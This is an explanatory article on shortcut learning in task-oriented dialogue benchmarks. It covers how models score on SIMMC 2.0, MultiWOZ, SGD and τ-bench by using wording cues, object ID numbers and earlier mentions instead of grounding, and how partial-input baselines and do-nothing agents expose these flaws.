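# Shortcut learning in task-oriented dialogue benchmarks: surface cues, object identifiers and information from earlier turns

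## What do these benchmarks ask of a model, and what counts as a shortcut?

Task-oriented dialogue is conversation in which a computer system helps a person complete a task, such as booking a hotel or choosing a jacket. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are collections of conversations with correct answers and a rule for scoring a model's answers against them. A model can score well without identifying what the user wanted, because certain words, names or ID numbers may happen to accompany the right answer throughout a collection. A model that has learned these patterns will do well only on conversations where they hold. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning.

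### A hotel booking and a shopping trip

Suppose a user asks for a cheap hotel in the north of the city. The system asks how long she will stay and how many people are coming, and she answers "two nights" and then "three of us". After each of her turns, the system has to update a record of everything she has asked for, which by the end reads area = north, price = cheap, nights = 2, people = 3. The headings in this record are called slots, the entries are values, and the whole record is the dialogue state. Keeping it up to date is called dialogue state tracking. The record must be exact because the system turns it into a request to another program. *Towards scalable multi-domain conversational agents*, a workshop talk by Zang, Rastogi and colleagues (2019), shows this step for a restaurant. A request for a table at Cascal at 6 pm today becomes a function call with fields for restaurant, time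 and date.

The shopping case adds a picture. A customer and an assistant look at the same clothes shop, and the customer asks what the jacket costs. Several jackets are in view, so the assistant asks which one she means. She says "the red one on the left", hears the price, and asks the assistant to put it in her cart. Working out which object "the red one on the left" and "it" refer to is coreference resolution. The assistant's question and her reply form a clarification exchange. To understand her reply, a model has to get "jacket" from her first turn and use the scene to find the red one on the left. Linking words to objects, the scene and earlier conversation in this way is called grounding, and the benchmark's designers hoped to measure this ability.

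### SIMMC 2.0

*SIMMC 2.0* (Kottur, Moon and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark that the shopping example imitates, Situated Interactive MultiModal Conversations. The dataset holds 11,244 dialogues, about 7,200 about fashion and 4,000 about furniture, with roughly five exchanges in each. Its predecessor, SIMMC 1.0, never showed more than three objects at a time. The average dialogue in SIMMC 2.0 has 19.7 objects in view, many of them partly hidden behind shelves or other stock. The fullest scene holds 141 objects, according to *Exploring Multi-Modal Representations for Ambiguity Detection & Coreference Resolution* (Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and colleagues, 2022).

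To create these conversations, the team built eight virtual shops by hand, seven for clothes and one for furniture. A program rearranged the stock in each shop 20 times, replacing a shirt only with another shirt or a related garment. Random camera positions then yielded 1,566 usable views. A second program simulated both customer and assistant, so no real customers took part. It drew a sequence of goals (browse, get information, refine the search), picked an action and some objects for each turn, and logged which objects the turn referred to. People then rewrote the simulated lines in natural English, keeping the objects and attributes unchanged.

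This method needs little manual labelling, since the simulator supplies the correct answers along with the dialogue. But any bias in the simulator, such as asking more often about recently mentioned objects, carries over into the data. All the shops in the dataset are also stocked from the same few hundred products. Kottur and colleagues report around 290 fashion items and 110 pieces of furniture, while Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Embed Multi-Modal Contexts for Situated Conversational Agents*, count 288 and 57.

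The benchmark sets four tasks.

| Task | What the model must produce | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Disambiguation | Yes or no: should the assistant ask what the user means? | Accuracy |
| Coreference resolution | The ID numbers of the objects the user refers to | Object F1 |
| Dialogue state tracking | The user's intent, slots and values, tied to objects | Intent F1 and slot F1 |
| Response | The assistant's next line, written or picked from 100 candidates | Word overlap with the reference line, or rank of the right candidate |

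In the coreference task, Kottur and colleagues say they don't score a mention if the assistant asks a clarification question immediately after it, because a phrase like "the one over there" may not be enough to identify the object.

Entrants in the first competition on the dataset soon reached about 95% accuracy on disambiguation, and the organisers replaced that task. *Overview of Situated and Interactive Multimodal Conversations (SIMMC) 2.1 Track* (Kottur, Moon and colleagues, 2023) describes the new task, in which the model must list every object that an ambiguous phrase could mean. Annotators marked the candidate objects for about 6,500 turns, with an average of 5.6 per turn, and reworded turns that were not ambiguous enough. The number of dialogues stayed at 11,244, but some sentences changed, so scores on SIMMC 2.0 and 2.1 do not come from exactly the same test.

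### What a model receives at test time

The rules on inputs matter because a shortcut can only use what the model receives. For the coreference task, a model gets the current user turn, the conversation so far and an image of the scene. It also gets a numbered box around each object, so it never has to locate objects in the image. Lee and colleagues, whose system won the coreference task in that first competition, describe the rules on product information. The model can use brand, size, price and customer rating in training and at test time. It can use colour, pattern, material and sleeve length only in training, a restriction meant to force it to recognise attributes such as "red" from the image.

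Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues point out that the rules permit two further inputs. One is a list of the objects that the assistant mentioned in each earlier turn, given as ID numbers, so the model needn't work out which objects were meant. The other is the full file describing the scene, which includes each object's product model. A system can therefore read off exactly which jacket is in the scene, even though it may not look up the jacket's colour. The benchmark's own baseline, a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-2, never processes the image. Kottur and colleagues call it a "soft oracle" because it takes the correct scene context as text.

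### Two text-only benchmarks

MultiWOZ and the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) are text-only, and state tracking is the central task on both. MultiWOZ covers bookings and enquiries. Researchers commonly use five of its domains (restaurant, hotel, train, attraction and taxi) with 30 slots, as in *Schema Graph-Guided Prompt for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2023). Every slot in the test conversations also occurs in training (*Enhancing Performance on Seen and Unseen Dialogue Scenarios*, 2023), so MultiWOZ in its usual form cannot show how a model handles new slots. Rastogi, Zang and colleagues built SGD to fill that gap (*Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents*, 2019). Each service in SGD, such as a restaurant-booking program, comes with a schema that lists its intents and slots and describes each in ordinary English. The model receives the schema as input and is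 supposed to use the descriptions to handle services not seen in training. SGD has 45 services in 20 domains by the count in *SGD-QA* (2021), and 77% of its test turns involve at least one service that is absent from training.

### Scene IDs and catalogue IDs

The answer to a SIMMC coreference question is a set of ID numbers, which belong to the boxes drawn in one particular scene. Kottur and colleagues call these IDs "canonical" but describe them inconsistently. In their summary table the catalogue defines the IDs, while in their description of the task each scene does. The annotations show that the IDs are specific to a scene. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues confirm this from the data files and give the example of ID 0, which could be a red jacket in one scene and a wooden table in another.

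A scene ID, then, is the number an object carries within one scene. A catalogue ID identifies a product model and stays the same wherever that product appears. With invented catalogue names, the difference looks like this:

| Shop | Scene ID | Object | Catalogue ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clothes shop | 0 | Red jacket | JACKET-17 |
| Furniture shop | 0 | Wooden table | TABLE-05 |
| Second clothes shop | 23 | The same red jacket | JACKET-17 |

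Unlike scene ID 0, the catalogue ID JACKET-17 has a stable meaning, so a model that has seen it often enough in training could learn that it goes with the words "red" and "jacket" without ever processing an image. Some systems make this easy by turning each catalogue ID into a single special word in the model's vocabulary. This word is called a global object token because it refers to the same product in every scene, in both training and test. The model still has to give its answer in scene IDs.

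### The two scores

Object F1 combines precision, the share of the predicted objects that are right, with recall, the share of the true objects that the model found. Say the user refers to objects 5 and 12 and the model answers 5, 7 and 9. One of three predictions is right, so precision is 1/3. The model found one of two true objects, so recall is 1/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = (1/3) / (5/6) = 0.4

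Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues describe the metric as "the mean" of precision and recall, which a reader could take for the ordinary average, here 0.417. The SIMMC 2.0 paper calls the metric F1 and gives no formula, so the standard definition, the harmonic mean, applies, and "mean" is probably shorthand. The difference between the two averages is small in this example but can be much larger. If a scene has 20 objects, only one of them correct, and a model names all 20, its precision is 0.05 and its recall is 1. The ordinary average would give this useless answer 0.525, whereas F1 gives it about 0.095.

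The F1 score also depends on how turns are pooled. If the model correctly names the only true object in a second turn, averaging the two turns' F1 scores gives (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. Adding up the counts first gives two correct objects out of four predicted and three true, for an F1 of 0.57. Scores from different evaluation scripts are comparable only if the scripts pool in the same way.

Joint goal accuracy, the usual score for state tracking on MultiWOZ and SGD, is stricter. It is the share of turns at which every slot and value in the dialogue state is correct. In the hotel booking, suppose the model records the area and price correctly after the first turn but writes 3 nights instead of 2 after the second. After the third, it adds the right number of people but leaves the number of nights wrong. Only the first turn counts as correct, so joint goal accuracy is 1/3, even though seven of the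 nine values in the three records (two of two, two of three, three of four) are right. Because the state accumulates, one early mistake can make every later turn count as wrong, so a low score may reflect many mistakes or only a few that were carried forward.

### What counts as a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the standard definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on the standard benchmark but fails under different conditions, where the rule the designers intended would still work. Every trained model implements a decision rule, which maps inputs to answers. Some rules fit only the training data, while shortcuts and the intended rule also work on new examples from the same source.

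In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. In a case with higher stakes, a system that detected pneumonia on X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

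The first test in each case missed the problem because researchers normally shuffle all the data and set some aside for testing, so the training and test examples come from the same distribution. If two rules give different answers in, for example, 1% of test cases, their accuracies can differ by at most one percentage point, even if one rule is right in every disputed case and the other in none. So if "pick the red one" and "pick the object mentioned last" lead to the same object in nearly every dialogue the simulator generated, they get nearly the same score, and more test dialogues from the same simulator will not separate them. To tell the rules apart, researchers have to create cases in which the red object and the last-mentioned object differ.

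Kottur and colleagues followed the normal practice of splitting the dataset at random for SIMMC 2.0, with 65% for training and the rest for development and testing. Each view of a shop appears in about seven dialogues on average, so most test dialogues almost certainly share a view with training dialogues and involve products from the same small catalogue.

The limitation applies to the overall score on such a test set. Researchers can still get evidence from the same data, for instance by scoring a chosen subset of turns separately or by withholding part of the input. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, survey language-understanding experiments that withheld input, in which models did well even when a person could have done little more than guess. Such a result proves that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a model given the full input relies on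 it. Geirhos and colleagues add that strong results from such stripped-down models do not show that neural networks are incapable of anything better. They advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the score equally well.

Many failures involve no shortcut. A model that confuses navy with black in a dim corner of the shop is using the right evidence but misreading it, and the mistake lowers its score on the ordinary test too. A shortcut raises the score on the ordinary test but fails when its cue stops predicting the answer, so a drop in score under that change suggests a shortcut. The altered test may also simply be harder for every model. Blurring the image, for example, would lower the score of a model that grounds every word properly.

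Not every easy cue is a shortcut. People tend to say "it" about the thing just mentioned, so an assistant that relies on this is using a pattern that will also hold in a real shop. The cue becomes a shortcut if the model picks the last-mentioned object even when the user says "no, the other one". Scene IDs, by contrast, are bookkeeping numbers that no customer knows, and having the ID 0 should not make an object more likely to be the one the customer wants. A model can legitimately use the IDs as labels to match an object in the scene to the same object in the list of earlier mentions.

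It is hard to say whether relying on catalogue IDs is a shortcut. A real shop knows its own stock, and an assistant that recognised JACKET-17 from the inventory would serve customers well until new jackets arrived. The organisers of the first SIMMC 2.0 competition did not want to reward this. In *Overview of Situated and Interactive Multimodal Conversations (SIMMC) 2.0 Track*, Kottur, Moon and colleagues note that retraining a model for every change of catalogue is not feasible and call for stricter tests to "discourage catalog memorization". Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is a matter of judgement, and Paullada and colleagues offer a way to make the choice explicit. A benchmark can represent a practical use, in which case its data should resemble what the system will meet there, or an ability, in which case success has to depend on that ability and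 carry over to other tasks. Memorising products is acceptable if the benchmark represents a shop whose stock never changes, but it is a shortcut if the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can match a description such as "the red one on the left" to the object it describes.

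## How well can a model score on wording alone, without seeing the scene?

The disambiguation task in SIMMC 2.0 is to decide whether the assistant should ask what the customer means, which ought to depend on what is in the shop. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues tested a range of models on this task without giving any of them the image. A model that received only the words of the customer's latest turn got 91.9% of the answers right. Guessing gets about half right, because 49.4% of the turns in their test data call for a question.

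| Model | Earlier turns in the input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 50.1% |
| Official GPT-2 baseline | 5 | 73.9% |
| The same baseline, tuned | None (or 5, see below) | 88.0% |
| LXMERT, with its image features set to zero | None | 89.4% |
| TOD-BERT | All | 91.5% |
| TOD-BERT, competition entry | None | 91.9% |

TOD-BERT is a language model with extra training on task-oriented dialogue, and LXMERT normally combines text with images. The paper is inconsistent about whether the tuned baseline used earlier turns. Its results table lists five as input, but in the text the team attributes the improvement to a new batch size and the removal of all history. Either way, accuracy rose by 14 points with no new information about the scene, so the official 73.9% is probably due more to poor training settings than to the difficulty of the task.

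A text-only entry scored 91.9%, so using the image could add at most about eight points. On the competition's hidden test set, the same entry scored 93.1%, only 1.6 points below the winner's 94.7%. These scores left little room for a model that examined the scene thoroughly to stand out.

### Which words give the answer away

To find out what the text models might be using, Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues counted the parts of speech in each turn and correlated the counts with the labels. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Prepositions (r = 0.402) and adjectives (r = 0.291) correlated with not needing a question, while words such as "what" and "who" correlated with needing one (r = 0.323). Turns that needed a question were also shorter, averaging 13.9 words compared with 18.7 for those that didn't.

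Prepositions often introduce a location, as in "on the top shelf", and adjectives describe what the object looks like, so both help to rule out the other objects in view. A fuller description also takes more words, which explains the link with length. The link with "what" and "who" is less obvious. It may arise because a customer who asks "What's the price on those two rugs?" wants a fact about particular products, and the assistant can't supply it without knowing which ones. Alternatively, the program that simulated the customers may have produced ambiguous requests in this form more often.

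None of these cues is strong by itself. Squaring the largest correlation coefficient gives 0.16, so the number of prepositions accounts for about 16% of the variation in the labels. If sentence lengths roughly follow a bell curve, a rule of asking a question after every short turn would be right about 62% of the time. To reach 91.9%, a model has to combine several cues or use others that the team did not count, such as whole phrases. The correlations describe the data, and the team offers them only as a hypothesis about what the models learned.

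A human assistant would also use some of this evidence. A customer who can see three red jackets has a reason to add "on the left", so her wording carries information about the scene. Someone taking orders by phone would be right to ask more questions after "that jacket" than after a long description. Because wording is legitimate evidence, the high text-only score does not prove that the labels are wrong or the sentences unnatural. Relying on wording becomes a problem when it suggests a different answer from the scene.

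### The same words in different scenes

Two short requests are enough to separate the cue from the correct answer.

| Customer's words | Scene | Should the assistant ask? |
|---|---|---|
| "How much is that jacket?" | One jacket among shirts | No |
| "How much is that jacket?" | Five jackets | Yes |
| "How much is the grey jacket on the left rack?" | One grey jacket on that rack | No |
| "How much is the grey jacket on the left rack?" | Three grey jackets on that rack | Yes |

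A rule that asks a question after bare requests but not after detailed ones gets the second and third rows right and the other two wrong. No text-only rule can do better, because it has to give the same answer to both rows with the same wording and so gets exactly one row in each such pair right.

Let p be the probability that a given wording calls for a question, taken over all the scenes in which customers use it. The best text-only rule picks the more common answer for each wording and is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). In a test made of matched pairs, p is 1/2 for every wording, so the best possible text-only accuracy is 50%. The results on SIMMC 2.0 mean that p is usually close to 0 or 1 in that dataset, which has many turns like those in the second and third rows and few like those in the first and fourth.

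### Testing a dataset by removing part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model that sees only part of the input its task is supposed to require. To use one, the researcher chooses which part to keep, removes the rest from every training and test example, then trains a new model from scratch and tests it (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*). Retraining matters, since a model trained on complete examples might fail on incomplete ones merely because they look unfamiliar, even if the remaining part contains a cue.

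Much of the early work used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The task requires both sentences, but on SNLI, a standard dataset for it, Feng and colleagues' classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone, compared with 88.3% with both sentences and about 33% for guessing. One reason is that crowdworkers asked to write a contradiction tend to use the same words as one another.

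Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, applied the idea to VisDial, a dataset of conversations about pictures. A model normally gets an image, the conversation so far and a new question, and has to rank 100 candidate answers. Their model used only the question to rank them. It relied on canonical correlation analysis, a 1930s statistical technique for finding how two sets of data vary together, and took two seconds to train. On average it ranked the recorded answer about 16th, while the best neural network in their comparison ranked it about 14th.

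VisDial's creators, Das, Parikh and Batra (2019), objected in *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"* that the simple model came close to their own networks only on average rank. It ranked the recorded answer first for 16.8% of questions, compared with about 42% for their networks. This criticism of the comparison is fair, but the same reply contains better evidence for the original complaint. One of their networks ranked the recorded answer first 39.8% of the time from the question alone, and adding the image and the conversation raised this only to 41.8%. Das and colleagues accept that VisDial "likely has many biases and trivial correlations".

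In an appendix added later, Massiceti and colleagues argue that a model can rank the recorded answer low and still give a good answer. For the question "Does she have long hair?", their model ranked the recorded answer, "No", 41st and put "No, it is short hair" first. The example shows how heavily the scoring penalizes synonyms, but it gives no reason to trust the model's answers, because a model without the picture can produce a plausible answer that is false.

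The effect of removing an input can also depend on how the agent was trained. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, tested agents that follow written directions through images of real houses. In houses absent from training, an agent without vision reached the goal 22.1% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the full agent. The agent without vision still had access to its previous action and to which moves a wall blocked, and the routes followed patterns, such as rarely turning left straight after turning right. These agents had trained only along correct routes. When agents instead followed their own choices during training, and so covered more of each house, the full agent scored 21.8% and the one without vision 13.9%. The first result alone would have suggested that vision was useless on this dataset. The team recommends removing language and vision in turn and reporting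 both results.

Thomason and colleagues also compared two datasets of questions about simulated rooms. On EQA, a model given only the question got 48.8% right, against 64.0% for the full model, partly because some questions have one dominant answer. For example, half of the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" are "grey". IQUAD's designers randomised the contents of the rooms so that the same question would have different answers in different rooms. On that dataset, the question-only model scored 41.7%, no better than always giving the most common answer, and the full model scored 88.3%.

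### Frequent phrases in MultiWOZ

MultiWOZ has no images, but most of the meaning can be removed from its text. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering*. They trained two existing systems to write the assistant's next reply, including the right names and values from the database, once on full conversations and once on versions that kept only frequent phrases. For example, "I need to find a moderately priced hotel" became "I need to". They judged 87% of the frequent phrases to carry little meaning.

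The scores hardly changed. Entity F1, which measures how well the names and values in the reply match the correct ones, fell from 35.8 to 34.3 for SimpleTOD, which is built on GPT-2, and from 33.8 to 32.7 for GLMP, an older kind of network. One explanation is that a few entities dominate the data. The ten most common make up about 64% of all entity mentions in the assistant's replies, so a model can get a good share of them right by learning which common name tends to follow which stock phrase.

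Yang and colleagues conclude that the systems trained on full conversations exploit these phrases too. The similar averages don't show this, because two models can both score 35 while getting different replies right. A score of 35 is also low, so the phrase-only versions were matching weak systems. The paper's tests on altered wording are more convincing. When a program paraphrased words in the users' turns, SimpleTOD's F1 dropped from 35.8 to 11.2.

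They tried two remedies on their own model. The first, adversarial filtering, removes training examples that are too easy. They trained 100 linear classifiers, each on a random 30% of the examples, and used each one to predict the answers for the other 70%. They discarded any example that the classifiers got right at least three quarters of the time, then repeated the process on the rest until a round removed fewer than 500 examples. This especially reduced the number of examples with the most common answers. The second remedy, contrastive pre-training, taught the model to represent a sentence in nearly the same way with and without its stock phrases. Entity F1 was as follows.

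| Test set | Neither remedy | Filtering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MultiWOZ | 36.7 | 31.4 | 31.0 |
| Words paraphrased | 11.3 | 27.2 | 29.9 |
| Words deleted | 12.7 | 26.5 | 29.3 |
| Sentences inserted | 16.5 | 21.3 | 28.7 |
| New split with fewer shared phrases | 15.8 | 20.3 | 29.8 |
| SGD, after training on MultiWOZ | 6.1 | 9.7 | 11.4 |

Filtering improved results on every test except the original one, where the score fell by more than five points. That drop is to be expected because filtering removes a cue that works on the original data. *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024), a survey of language-understanding research, reports the same trade-off for other methods of removing shortcuts. Deleting words can destroy information that any model would need, but that cannot explain the 14-point gap between the first two columns, because all the models in that row received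 the same damaged text.

The new split somewhat favors the second remedy, which trains the model to ignore stock phrases, because the team built the split around phrase overlap. SGD is a fairer test because other researchers collected it for other purposes. The remedies nearly doubled the score on SGD, but it was still too low to be useful in practice.

### What a low or high score leaves open

A filter can remove only what its classifiers can detect. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers chose wrong answers that fooled simple classifiers, including some that saw only part of the input. BERT, a much stronger language model, then solved it easily from the full input.

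They also object more generally that a partial-input baseline can fail on a dataset that is trivially easy to cheat on. To show this, they added one code word to each premise in SNLI (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), so that the two code words together determined the label.

| Code word in premise | With B | With D | With F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Implies | Neither | Contradicts |
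| C | Contradicts | Implies | Neither |
| E | Neither | Contradicts | Implies |

Every code word appears with all three labels, so no code word indicates the label by itself. A model that reads both sentences can memorise the nine combinations and get every answer right without understanding the rest of the text.

Real data contain milder cases. Feng and colleagues gave their hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the extra word solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis alone could not. With "camera" added, the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling. In SIMMC, a similar pattern might link the word "that" with the number of objects in view. A model could score well by asking a clarifying question whenever the user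 says "that" in a crowded scene, even though having 60 tables in view doesn't make "that jacket" ambiguous.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of tests for language-inference data, notes that an above-chance score does not show which cue is responsible. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) explains that researchers usually check whether a model with the full input relies on a cue by testing it on new examples where the cue no longer predicts the right answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) does this for language inference, using changed versions of an example to check whether a model responds to both sentences. For SIMMC, the equivalent would be to keep the customer's words but swap the scene for one with only one jacket. A model that still asks "which one?" is relying on the wording.

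### An agent that does nothing

The most extreme partial-input baseline uses no input at all. In τ-bench, an AI agent acts as a customer-service assistant for an airline or a shop. It talks with a simulated customer, follows company policy and uses software tools to change bookings or orders. Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested an agent that stops without doing anything (*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, 2025). It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, passed 35% of the airline tasks.

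This happens because the grading compares the final database with the correct one and, for some tasks, searches the agent's replies for required text. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, check whether it is refundable and, if not, refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never answers also leaves it unchanged, so it passes too. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that recited the whole database also passed the tasks that require a piece of text, which brought its score to 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail.

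An agent that does nothing also avoids the most damaging mistakes. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) analysed records of agents working on τ-bench and found that each additional wrong step that changes the database cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks. An idle agent never takes such a step. It also behaves the same way every time, so it scores the same 38% on the benchmark's reliability measure, which counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds on all of several attempts.

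The benchmark has since had substantial corrections. On Princeton HAL's public leaderboard for AI agents, the *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists known problems in 24 of the 50, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. The leaderboard takes its main results from the other 26, according to its *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set. A new version, τ³-bench, came out on 18 March 2026, according to Victor Barres, one of its developers. The company Sierra describes a broad set of fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

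The 38% figure therefore applies only to the original airline tasks (19 of 50), not to the revised ones. Even with a correct answer key, an agent that ignored the customer can still pass a refusal task unless the grader also checks what the agent said. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers publish the score of a do-nothing agent alongside their other results, and each revised version of τ-bench needs its own do-nothing score.

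A model can also score well using only a step's position. In some benchmarks, the model gets the record of an agent's failed attempt and must identify the step that caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench have a decisive step that researchers can confirm by replaying the attempt. In the others, the labelled step is nearly always where the agent gave up, so picking the last step without reading any of them is nearly always right. On the failures with a confirmed step, rules based on position do little better than chance.

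## What do object ID numbers give away?

The official GPT-2 baseline gets an object F1 of 36.6 out of 100 on coreference resolution, even though it doesn't receive a list of the objects in the scene. In this task, the model has to pick out particular objects by number from a scene that may hold dozens. That looks harder to solve by a shortcut than a yes-or-no task such as disambiguation, where a model has plenty of room to guess from the wording.

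### How the baseline produces its answer

GPT-2 continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kottur and colleagues fine-tuned it to generate, given a shopping conversation, the customer's intent, the slots, the ID numbers of the objects she refers to and the assistant's reply. The ID numbers are its answer to the coreference question, and it writes them as a few digits between two special markers. Objects that the assistant mentioned earlier appear in the conversation as ID numbers in the same format.

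*SimpleMTOD* (Hemanthage, Dondrup and colleagues, 2023) includes an example dialogue in which the assistant offers a maroon dress, a brown one and a grey one, and the annotation lists objects 42, 14 and 36. The customer asks whether the grey one has good reviews. The right answer is object 36, and the best clue to it in the baseline's input is that 36 comes third in the annotation's list, just as the grey dress comes third in the assistant's sentence.

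Kottur and colleagues describe the baseline as a "soft oracle" with the correct scene context. That context consists only of the IDs of objects already mentioned, not an inventory of the shop. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues, who re-ran the baseline and got 36.4, report that it has no information about how many objects are in the scene or which ID numbers they have.

Part of the baseline's low score comes from writing out ID numbers as its answer. Lee and colleagues trained one of their own models on the coreference task in two ways. It scored 45.6 when it wrote out ID numbers, as the baseline does, and 67.8 when it answered yes or no for each object in the scene.

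### Repeating what the assistant just mentioned

The simplest rule is to repeat every object in the assistant's last turn. It requires no training and uses nothing the customer says. For the three dresses, it gives 42, 14 and 36, with a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. On the public test split, where Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues ran all their comparisons, the rule scored 33.16, against 36.37 for their copy of the baseline. Repeating the objects from all earlier turns scored slightly lower, at 32.15, probably because the longer list contains more wrong objects.

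Of the IDs the baseline wrote, 51.6% had come up earlier in the conversation and 48.4% were new, so it did more than copy. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues don't report how many of the new IDs were right. If nearly all were wrong, the baseline must have chosen among the mentioned objects with some accuracy to outscore the copying rule. If many were right, it had another source of information. The baseline also scored 44.1 on the competition's hidden test set, more than seven points higher than on the public split, but there is no copying score on that set for comparison.

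Better systems also gain from information about what the assistant has mentioned. *UNITER-Based Situated Coreference Resolution with Rich Multimodal Input* (Huang, Wang and Tam, 2021) describes the runner-up in the coreference task of the first SIMMC 2.0 competition, a system built on UNITER, a network that combines images and text. After the competition, the team added a yes-or-no flag to each object for whether the assistant had already mentioned it, which raised their best single model's score from 67.4 to 72.8.

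Large language models rely on the same information even without training on SIMMC. In *Reasoning over Object Descriptions Improves Coreference Resolution in Task-Based Dialogue Systems*, Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle (2026) gave two open models three worked examples and a written description of every object in the scene, including its colour and type. They then removed either the earlier object IDs or the descriptions.

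| Input | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40.86 | 51.14 |
| No earlier object IDs | 30.31 | 46.54 |
| No object descriptions | 42.93 | 50.51 |

Without the descriptions, a model can use almost nothing except the conversation and the objects mentioned in it, yet neither score fell by as much as a point, and Qwen's rose. With only three examples, the models can hardly have memorised which ID numbers are common in the dataset, so they were most likely choosing among the mentioned objects. Both models did better when Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle also prompted them to match the customer's words to the descriptions step by step, with scores rising to 53.35 and 60.02.

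### Betting on low numbers

Copying IDs from earlier turns cannot find an object that the assistant has never mentioned, but the numbering gives some help with these objects. IDs in a scene may skip numbers, and in some scenes they start at 60, but Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues found that 52.5% of the correct IDs are below 10 and 30.1% are below 5.

They tested this by answering each turn with one random number. Numbers from 0 to 140 scored 0.65, and numbers from 0 to 4 scored 4.69, about seven times as much. Both scores are close to what simple arithmetic predicts. A guess among 141 numbers is right about 0.7% of the time. The numbers from 0 to 4 make up 30.1% of the answers, so a guess among those five is right about 6% of the time. The measured score is a little lower because some turns refer to no object and others to several.

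The skew could arise without a fault in the simulator, because a scene with ten objects needs only ten numbers. Low numbers therefore appear in most scenes and high ones only in crowded scenes. According to Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle, furniture scenes hold slightly over ten objects on average and fashion scenes more than 30. A model that always chose low numbers would do badly in crowded fashion scenes but lose little overall, because only a minority of the answers have high numbers. However, a score of 4.69 is far below the baseline's, so this preference can account for only a small part of the baseline's score.

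### Linking words to numbers

Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues also removed the mentioned IDs from the baseline's input, leaving only the words of the conversation. The score fell from 36.37 to 15.23, which is still more than three times the score for random low numbers. They suggest that the model had learned something about the kind of object each ID refers to. ID 0, for instance, is a jacket 36% of the time and a blouse 18% of the time.

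Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look. What a model needs is the chance that the answer is ID 0 when the customer asks for a jacket, which Bayes' rule gives as

P(ID 0 | jacket) = P(jacket | ID 0) × P(ID 0) / P(jacket)

If jackets make up 36% of all objects, as they do of objects with ID 0, then P(jacket | ID 0) equals P(jacket), and the word "jacket" makes ID 0 no more likely than before. The word would help identify ID 0 only if jackets were more common under ID 0 than elsewhere. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues give no figures on that, but they describe the mix of objects under each ID as mirroring the mix in the whole dataset.

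Two other explanations could account for part of the 15.23. First, a trained model can learn to recognise from the wording that the customer isn't referring to a particular object, as in "Do you have any jackets?", and leave the answer empty. The random rules name an object on every turn, which lowers their precision. Second, test dialogues reuse views of the shops from training, so a phrase such as "the black top on the long rack" may refer to the same object, with the same number, as it did in training. A model could memorise the phrase and the number together.

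Renumbering the objects at random in every test dialogue, with the earlier mentions and correct answers changed to match, would help to separate these explanations. The task would stay the same for a model that uses the numbers as labels, and a model that has learned when to give an empty answer would keep that advantage. A preference for low numbers, or a memorised pairing of phrase and number, would no longer help.

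### What the numbers do in a model that receives the scene

The team's own model, built on LXMERT, scores every object in the scene, one at a time. The text for each object consists of the assistant's last turn, the IDs mentioned in that turn, the customer's turn, the object's own ID and a short description such as "white blouse hanging". The model combines this text with features from the part of the image that shows the object and outputs a probability that the customer means it. The answer includes every object whose probability is above a threshold, usually between 0.3 and 0.4. The descriptions come from a separate vision model, whose average accuracy on colour and type was about 65%.

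Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues then removed the inputs in turn.

| Input removed | Object F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.83 | |
| Assistant's last turn | 60.74 | −0.09 |
| Image features | 57.44 | −3.39 |
| Descriptions | 54.50 | −6.33 |
| Object IDs in the descriptions | 48.98 | −11.85 |
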